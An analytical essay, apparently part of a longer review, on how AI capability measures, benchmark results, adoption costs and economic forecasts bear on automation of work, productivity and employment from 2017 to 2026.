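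The 2023 estimate has held up better, partly because it made a weaker claim. Much of the software it depended on didn't exist yet, and developers have since built a good deal of it, including agents that open files and run programs. But an exposure score doesn't include an error rate or a price. Two tasks can have the same score even if checking the output takes a minute for one and a day for the other.

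### McKinsey's revised dates

In 2017, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that half of all work activities would be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years. In *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), it moved the range to between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045.

McKinsey's analysts broke occupations into about 2,100 activities and listed which of 18 capabilities each one requires. They estimated when machines would match people at each capability, then added time for developing products, for costs to fall below wages, and for employers to adopt them. Much of the change from McKinsey's earlier analysis came from new estimates for language. The earlier analysis gave 2027 as the earliest date for machines to match the median person at understanding ordinary language, and the new one gave 2023. Activities that need this skill take up about a quarter of all working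 time.

McKinsey's ten-year revision, to 2045, stayed well inside its original range, because in 2017 it had been uncertain enough to allow for faster progress. But that range spanned 40 years, so it was little help to anyone deciding whom to train or hire.

### Vision tasks that didn't pay

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this for image recognition in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running such a system, and compared that cost with the wages the system would save.

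One example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Bakers spend roughly 6% of their time checking the quality of food by eye, so a camera system that did all the checking would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. A company with 1,000 such bakers would save almost $2.9 million a year and could use much the same system.

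Across the economy, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to tasks that firms could profitably automate. Most firms were too small to spread the cost of a custom system. If that cost fell by half every year, machines would be cheaper than people for half of the vision tasks by 2026, but people would still be cheaper for some tasks even in 2042.

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that each task would need its own specially trained system. General models that can read images weaken that assumption because thousands of customers share the cost of training them, but the remaining costs are still large. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes a newer MIT working paper, whose researchers estimate that less than 4% of US labour compensation is worth automating with computer vision. They found full automation worthwhile for relatively few tasks and partial automation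 for far more. A firm can let a system handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person, so it doesn't have to pay for the last few points of accuracy.

### Workers' ratings of AI output

All these estimates depend on someone's opinion of what AI could do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead had language models attempt the tasks. They started with O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They produced about 12,000 specific examples covering 6,648 of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models.

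People with experience of the work then rated more than 60,000 answers on a scale of 1 to 9, judging them as a manager would. A 7 meant that the answer was only just good enough for the manager to use without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, about 50% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9.

The study's title refers to two ways that AI might spread through the labour market. If AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, new models will soon succeed almost every time at slightly longer tasks that earlier models almost always failed, like a crashing wave. If the rate falls slowly, each new model does a little better on tasks of every length, like a rising tide.

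The ratings fit the tide pattern, since success rates fell only gradually as tasks got longer. The curve fitted to all models puts the success rate at about 68% on tasks that take a person ten minutes and 57% on tasks that take ten hours. At that slope, a model that succeeds 60% of the time would drop to about 53% on tasks ten times as long. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, it would drop to 34%.

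Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, the best models will produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. An earlier version of the study, with about 17,000 ratings, projected 80% to 95% by 2029, and the extra year of progress accounts for most of the difference.

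The July 2026 version also reports that the length of task models can do at a given success rate was doubling every 2.7 months, faster than METR measured. But success rates in this study fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which models reach a given rate. If success had fallen as steeply as in METR's data, the same yearly improvement would have given a doubling time of almost 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, and doubling times from the two studies are not directly comparable.

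### Objections to the rising tide

The study can't show that AI improves gradually at individual tasks, since many sudden jumps at different times would also average out to a smooth rise. If so, someone whose job depends heavily on one of those tasks would still face an abrupt change. The results do count against the idea that AI becomes able to do large groups of tasks of similar length at the same time, which is what a government planning for unemployment would most want to know.

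The format may also have flattened the curve. Models got all the information they needed in the prompt and had to answer in no more than 700 words. Mertens and colleagues think the limit mattered little because 84% of answers were under 600 words, but the models had been told the limit and may have shortened their answers to fit it. Work that takes a person a week usually involves writing more than 700 words or finding the information first, so some of the "long" tasks in the study were probably only the easy part of the real ones.

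The ratings are also open to doubt. *Crashing Waves* counts an answer as a success if a rater finds it usable, but some mistakes appear only when somebody uses the work. *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the earlier version, suggests that raters may have been more generous to answers on long tasks, and points out that a "minimally sufficient" legal brief saves no time if a lawyer has to verify everything in it. The post is a layperson's review written with the help of chatbots, but both objections are reasonable. If raters missed more faults on long tasks, the true curve is steeper than the measured one.

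Raters also estimated how long each task takes, whereas METR timed people. Errors in these estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope. Mertens and colleagues think the difference in the kind of work is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks often have one right answer, and a single mistake can make the result wrong, while a letter or lesson plan can be acceptable in many forms.

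In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as a forecast that firms will automate 60% of such tasks, because employers have to gather the information that the study's prompts supplied.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used a much harder test in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects that paid freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was about $630.

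An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the freelancer had and has to deliver the finished product. For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts and videos that stopped too early. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

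That looks much more like a wave than a tide. A project fails if any important part fails. If a typical project had 20 parts that all had to be right, raising the success rate on each part from 83% to 96% would raise the score from 2.5% to 41.3%. The workers in the Mertens study judged shorter answers by a more forgiving standard, so they would have seen steady improvement in the same models.

The jump does matter, though, to a client who tries the agent first and hires a freelancer whenever the result isn't good enough. At the average project price of $630, this saves money only if running the agent and reviewing its work cost less than $630 times the success rate. That limit was about $16 per project in October 2025, which wouldn't pay for much reviewing, and about $260 by November 2026. This calculation assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which is probably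 too generous.

### Coding agents

Software was one of the first kinds of work in which it became practical to leave AI agents running unattended for long periods. This was mainly because agents became able to notice and fix enough of their own mistakes to keep going.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, describes two programming projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years. Agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work after the author spent an hour or two writing instructions. They first wrote a set of tests, then kept changing the program to pass more of them. A bad decision lowered the test results, so the agents could usually find and reverse it.

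The author estimated that on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had previously expected it to be four times as long. But the agents wrote poor-quality code, prioritized badly and often stopped before they had finished.

Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe a smaller example in more detail. They had Google's Gemini 4 Argon look for ways to speed up a program of about 205,000 lines, which already had nearly 17,000 tests. After an 11-hour run, engineers accepted two of its changes and rejected four. One accepted change cut the time the program took to prepare long sessions by about 40%.

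The engineers lost only the time they spent reading the four bad suggestions, and they didn't have to attend to the run overnight. Software translated into a new programming language is also fairly easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Google's agents are helping to move projects of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*.

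Lower prices don't explain the growth in use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher's use of coding agents was worth a little over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August 2026. By October it was $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but few employers would spend nearly that much on a tool that only saved some typing.

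### Machine-checked software proofs

Testing can reveal some of a program's faults but miss others. Formal verification can rule out faults by using a proof checker, like those used in mathematics, to check a proof that the program has a precisely stated property.

This has been possible for decades, but it was too expensive for all but the few programs whose failure would be extremely damaging. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. If a year of an expert's time costs $200,000, that is $4 million, or about $460 a line.

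In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, the property to be proved was false because of faults that Claude had to fix first.

The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the fall in cost. The seL4 proof shows that the program does everything its specification requires, and many useful security properties are narrower than that. One of the new results, for a library used with RISC-V chips, shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size, but they could still give wrong answers.

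Still, the main obstacle was the cost of expert labour, and AI removes much of that cost. The result is no less trustworthy, because the checker rejects Claude's faulty steps just as it would a person's. People mainly have to choose the right property and check that it is stated correctly.

### Screening for eye disease

By 2016, deep learning had become good at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) tested a Google system on two sets of retinal photographs. When set to miss few cases, it caught about 97% of the photographs showing disease that needed a specialist and correctly cleared more than 93% of the others.

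When Google tried a system in Thai clinics, the photographs were often worse than those in the tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses took the pictures in rooms that weren't fully dark. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

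In 2018, American regulators authorised another company's system that makes the decision without a doctor. Use grew slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of screening in a large insurance database up to mid-2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most should have their eyes checked every year or two.

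Unlike a coding agent, the software can't improve its own input or easily try again. Even with a model that was 99% accurate, a clinic would still need a camera, someone trained to use it, a way to get paid, and a specialist who can see the patients it refers.

### Data from inside the AI companies

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks have greatly exaggerated what AI can do at work. His evidence is unusually good because it comes from companies with strong reasons to use AI well. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

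In its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, although agents were automating some parts of it.

In the November instalment of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines these figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

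| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's type of curve gives a rough 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time is therefore about five months, somewhat longer than the 3.6 months METR measured. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates are much less certain because they extend the curve far below two hours, but the October figure matches Naam's estimate.

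Naam is therefore right that agents are far less reliable at work than benchmark charts suggest, but they aren't necessarily less useful. A researcher who corrects an agent once and then gets a good result has still saved time, but the task counts as a failure in the November figures. In September OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

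OpenAI warned that part of the measured improvement could also come from researchers delegating different tasks, rather than from better agents. Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which would overstate the gains, or they may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would understate the gains.

### The reply from time-horizon researchers

METR's researchers have never presented the time horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. Kwa and colleagues listed several ways their tasks are easier than real work. For example, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Lee adds that tasks at work depend on one another, goals shift, and people may disagree about whether a result is good.

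A large part of the gap comes from whose time each organization uses to gauge a task's length. METR times people who are new to a project. On problems from its own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders it had hired. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time its own researchers would need. If so, a 50% horizon of a little over two hours at OpenAI would be roughly 11 to 40 hours by METR's measure, and METR's figure for public models in November was up to 27 hours.

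The same adjustment explains part of the gap at 80% success. METR's 3 hours 6 minutes for the preview of Claude Mythos is about 12 times Naam's 16 minutes. His larger ratio of 33 compares OpenAI's data with a horizon inferred from the benchmark scores of newer models that METR hadn't measured. But the 5-to-18 range comes from only a few tasks, so the agreement could be partly luck. The Redwood Research author, who had less data early in the year, thought horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than METR's.

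In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin sees the same 5-to-18 range as a reason to reject the measurements altogether. METR recruited many of its testers through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, with speed bonuses that mostly went to the fastest. Most of METR's tests came from one collection, and about a third of the tasks in that collection had published solutions, which models could have seen in training. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

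The usual defence is that the trend matters more than the level, because the doubling time doesn't change if every human time is ten times too long. Kwa and colleagues also found that performance on messier tasks, though lower, improved at a similar rate. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. If outsiders take 5 times as long as experts on one-hour tasks and 10 times as long on ten-hour tasks, a rise from one hour to ten in METR's estimates is a rise from 12 minutes to one hour for an expert, which is fivefold instead of tenfold. A measured doubling time of seven months would then really be about ten months, a serious correction that still leaves fast exponential growth.

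It wouldn't explain why the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown so little. Differences between kinds of work offer a better explanation. Suppose a quarter of all tasks are of a kind that agents complete only 25% of the time, whatever their length. If the agents were perfect at everything else, their overall success rate would still be only 81%. They could come to handle much longer tasks in most of their work, but the 80% horizon would stay short until they improved at the kind they do worst.

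## 2023 to 2026: predictions about jobs and growth when AI's abilities are uncertain

To forecast growth or unemployment, economists have to add up AI's effects on millions of tasks, but researchers have tested AI on only a small fraction of them. Economists fill the gap with assumptions about what AI can do, how much of that employers will use, and how much money it will save. Using much the same formula, they have estimated that AI will add anywhere from less than 0.1 to more than 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

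### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize later that year, estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years. This is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and equipment. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his calculation as a product of four inputs:

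- the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI (20%)
- the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years (23%)
- the average saving in labour costs on those tasks (27%)
- labour's share of the value these tasks produce (53.5%)

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Multiplying only the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's work that AI will change, a little under 5%. Acemoglu then cut the estimate to less than 0.55%. He argued, in a sentence quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while many later ones depend on context and have no clear measure of success. He expects GDP to rise by about 1.5% over the decade, more than productivity, because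 firms will also invest in more equipment.

The first input came from *GPTs are GPTs*, the exposure study, and the second came from the study of vision tasks, which found that most firms were too small to pay for a custom system. The result is very sensitive to both inputs, and neither measures what AI could do across the economy in 2034.

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% |
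| Half of the exposed tasks are profitable to automate | 1.4% |
| Half of GDP comes from exposed tasks | 1.7% |
| Both of these changes | 3.6% |
| Both, and a cost saving of 40% | 5.4% |

An exposed share of one half is plausible, since the exposure study put the figure at about half once it counted software built around the models. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two economists who used the same formula in 2024, chose 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% for the four inputs and got 6.8%, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. None of their inputs is more than three times his, but several are moderately higher, and multiplying them together produces the tenfold gap.

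### Acemoglu's reasons and his critics' replies

Acemoglu has kept his estimate. In an essay of October 2026, he called it "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, and explained it slightly differently. He expects that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of American work. He expects firms to automate only a quarter of that within ten years, judging by how electricity and computers spread. His main comparison, according to Inc. Russia, is with electricity. The first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in the 1920s only half of factories and homes used electricity.

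Acemoglu also cites his own use of speech recognition software, which he has relied on for dictation since 1997, when he developed trouble with his hands. A recent version is advertised as 99% accurate, but the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email. This need for checking explains why a very accurate tool can still save little time.

Acemoglu concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but he thinks the forecast is holding up because few products are easy to adopt and change how a firm works. His position is coherent, but it means that one of his inputs must have fallen as another rose. If half of all work is now exposed to AI and AI will still change only 5% of all work, firms will automate about a tenth of what AI could help with, down from a quarter.

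Critics have attacked both the inputs and the formula. An early version of Acemoglu's paper estimated a gain of 0.71% over the whole decade, but the economics blog *Marginal Revolution* considered 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. The formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do, so even a valuable new drug or a faster way of designing chips adds nothing to the total.

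The objection about research has become stronger since 2024. AI systems now prove major theorems, and METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help with research. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't raise GDP, and discoveries that do will usually have to be tested, manufactured and sold first. Leaving out new discoveries may not make Acemoglu's estimate much less accurate over ten years, but it probably would over thirty.

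The vision study is a weak basis for predictions now that general models can replace many custom systems. Acemoglu's newer argument, based on electricity's history, avoids this problem, but it depends on AI spreading about as fast as electricity, which needed new wiring in every building.

### The Karger survey

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people to forecast AI's abilities and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours. They had invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, so those who answered were a small group, unusually willing to complete a long survey, though reweighting the economists by experience and location made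 little difference to the results.

Respondents first assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

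Respondents then forecast economic growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), first overall and then assuming each scenario had come true. The table gives the median forecasts, with growth as a yearly average for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid progress | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid progress |
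|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even if AI could outdo people at most tasks by 2030, the expert groups together expected growth of around 4% a year, roughly the American average from 1951 to 1973. Labor force participation would fall from about 62% to 55%, a level last seen before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Some of that fall would happen anyway as the population ages. If AI progressed slowly, economists expected participation of 59.2%. The gap of 4.2 points, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. This figure is rough because a world with rapid AI progress would differ from a slower one in other ways too.

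The economists thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not, but they forecast growth of only 2.5% for 2025 to 2029, barely above the recent 2.4%, because they expected moderate progress to add very little. Their median forecasts for that period were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one, and weighting these by the economists' probabilities gives 2.5%. In their written reasons, they mostly cited the long delays between the arrival of earlier technologies and their effect on productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

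The survey page showed respondents a chart of past growth, which may have pulled their answers toward past rates. The sample may also have missed people with the most extreme expectations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists' median unemployment forecast for 2030 under rapid progress was 6%.

### How much better capability forecasts could help

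Two people can disagree about future growth because they disagree about AI or because they disagree about the economy. Suppose both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their average forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, and they differ only because of their views about AI. Suppose instead that both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 7%. Their average forecasts are then 2.2% and 3.0%. A perfect forecast of AI's abilities wouldn't settle their disagreement about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

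Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling the economists' probability distributions and splitting the variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. The results for growth in 2030 were as follows.

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
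| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement among economists accounts for only 16.4% of the total spread in their forecasts, and nearly all of it is about what capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty, since individual economists gave wide ranges even when told how capable AI would be.

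These figures give a rough limit on how much a perfect forecast of AI's abilities could help these economists. It would remove the variance in the last two rows, about 5% of the total. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would fall from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. For participation in 2050, it would fall from 6.7 points to 6.6.

The limit is slightly looser than that sounds, because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios and so leaves out any difference between them. The rapid scenario also contributes little partly because economists thought it unlikely. But even if they had given it a 50% chance, and average growth were one percentage point higher under it, the choice of scenario would still account for only about 8% of the variance, because their forecasts for the scenarios overlap so much.

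A more serious problem is that the "rapid" scenario covers a wide range of AI abilities. One economist may have imagined an AI that only just surpasses people at most office work, and another an AI that runs laboratories without people. If so, some of their apparent disagreement about economics is disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots.

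The method measures what forecasters believe, so it can't show that AI's abilities matter little to growth. Economists could all be wrong about that in the same way. In February 2026, a separate panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than this sample had, yet its economic forecasts were almost the same. Either those forecasters have good reasons to expect slow adoption, or they haven't worked out what their own beliefs about AI imply for the economy.

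### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to compare workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. After generative AI spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to those in less exposed ones. Older workers saw little effect.

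The decline is relative, so it can be larger than the share of jobs lost. If exposed jobs for young people fell from 100 to 94 while the others grew from 100 to 108, the relative decline would be 13%, although only 6% of the exposed jobs had gone. Payroll records are large and accurate enough to show a change in such a narrow group, which a household survey might miss. But they don't show why an employer stopped hiring, and some of the young people may have found work elsewhere.

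Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark. They also tested the proposed cause directly by checking whether the decline was larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, as it should have been if AI was replacing young workers. The decline wasn't closely linked to adoption, which suggests that something else was reducing hiring. This isn't conclusive, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI might still stop hiring juniors if it expects to need fewer of them soon. The study also dates from 2025, before agents could do long tasks reliably.

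Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davis in which employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there hadn't fallen. If firms simply wanted fewer workers, both would usually fall. Firms may be keeping experienced people and hiring fewer beginners, which would by itself raise the average wage because beginners earn less. To learn more, researchers need to follow the same people's pay over time.

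Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. This counts against a large, general upheaval, but it is weak evidence about beginners. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce and 13% of them lose their jobs, total employment falls by about a quarter of a percent, which normal fluctuations would hide, so both results can be right. In Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Brynjolfsson himself sees no sign of economy-wide job destruction, though he expects entry-level jobs to suffer.

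### Interest rates and the missing white-collar jobs

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make long-term projects more expensive, and they hurt technology companies that had hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. Those companies also employ many programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI. A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations therefore can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of higher rates.

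The age of the workers affected doesn't show whether AI or high interest rates are responsible either. Firms that want to shrink for any reason often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners first. Comparing workers within the same firm is better because it cancels out shocks that affect the whole firm. But high interest rates could still hurt junior programmers more than their colleagues if a firm cancels the projects it would have trained them on.

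Interest rates may not fully explain the fall in the share of new technology hires with little experience. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but only 7% by late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Most of this fall came after the Federal Reserve finished raising rates in the summer of 2023. However, companies adjust their hiring plans slowly, and 15 companies are a small sample. The Institute's expert panel expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expect it to recover partially to 10%.

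In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, published a broader estimate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have had 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown think most of the missing workers were never hired, and name AI as a possible cause alongside interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

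Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the shortfall of 1.5 million depends on a trend line. The shortfall is 4.5% of the expected total and has built up over about seven years. It would disappear if the trend line assumed that white-collar employment would grow about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before, for example because fewer young people were entering the workforce. The decline also began about a month after GPT-4's release, when few employers could have replaced anyone with it.

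Job advertisements come closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. These percentages are relative, so if the average share was 20%, a drop of 8% would bring it to 18.4%. The average also includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when many of the industries that use AI widely over-hired. The evidence is consistent with an effect of AI on beginners, but doesn't yet show how large it is.

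### Productivity so far

Growth statistics are even less conclusive. In Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson argues that American data for 2025 show firms moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase" in which output rises. In his view, a new technology first lowers measured productivity because firms spend time and money reorganising before they see results. He adds that confirming the change would take several more periods of strong growth.

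Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) disagree about the cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they attribute the recent pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that AI's effects on productivity are small, and that its effects on the labour market are small and somewhat mixed. Adoption is growing quickly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of this work by June 2026, so it doesn't cover the second half of the year.

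It is too early to learn much from productivity data. Total factor productivity had grown by about 1% a year over the previous five years, and the computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 points. If Acemoglu is right, AI adds 0.07 points a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If Aghion and Bunel are right, AI will add about as much as the computer boom did, but not necessarily from the first year. The small effects so far are therefore consistent with both Acemoglu's estimate and the early years of a much larger change.

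### Slow adoption or sudden replacement

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. A good argument for this is that most firms have built their procedures around people, with managers who know whom to ask, customers who expect a named contact, and rules about who is responsible for a mistake. An AI system that writes a report in a minute saves little if the report then waits two weeks for approval. The gains come when a firm redesigns the whole process, which it learns to do by trial and error.

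The rest of the economy can also hold growth back. Suppose AI makes half of everything people buy almost free to produce, and people want the two halves in fixed proportions. Even if every displaced worker moves into the other half, total output can only double. Most people would then work in construction, childcare and nursing, and growth would depend on how fast those fields improved. This is one reason economists don't expect even very capable AI to produce the 30% annual growth that some AI researchers expect.

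Considerable evidence supports this view. The number of radiologists grew after AI learned to read scans, AI eye screening spread slowly through clinics, and Federal Reserve figures show that most firms use AI only lightly. AI companies' predictions have also been too hasty. In May 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would match people at most professional tasks, including accounting and law, within 12 to 18 months. By October he was calling fears about jobs exaggerated, according to Inc. Russia.

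But in all these examples AI did only part of a job, and the argument for faster effects is that AI able to do the whole job would be different. If AI does half of a worker's tasks in no time, the worker can produce up to twice as much. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred times. As long as some tasks remain, the employer still needs a person, and may hire more people if lower prices bring in enough customers. If a firm's workers become twice as productive and its sales triple, it needs 50% more of them. At 100%, the employer doesn't need the worker at all, and further growth in sales doesn't create more of those jobs.

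Whole-job automation would also avoid many of the delays that slowed electricity. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an AI system that can read email, join meetings and ask for missing documents fits into procedures designed for people. Existing firms don't all have to change either, because new firms with very few employees can take their customers. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

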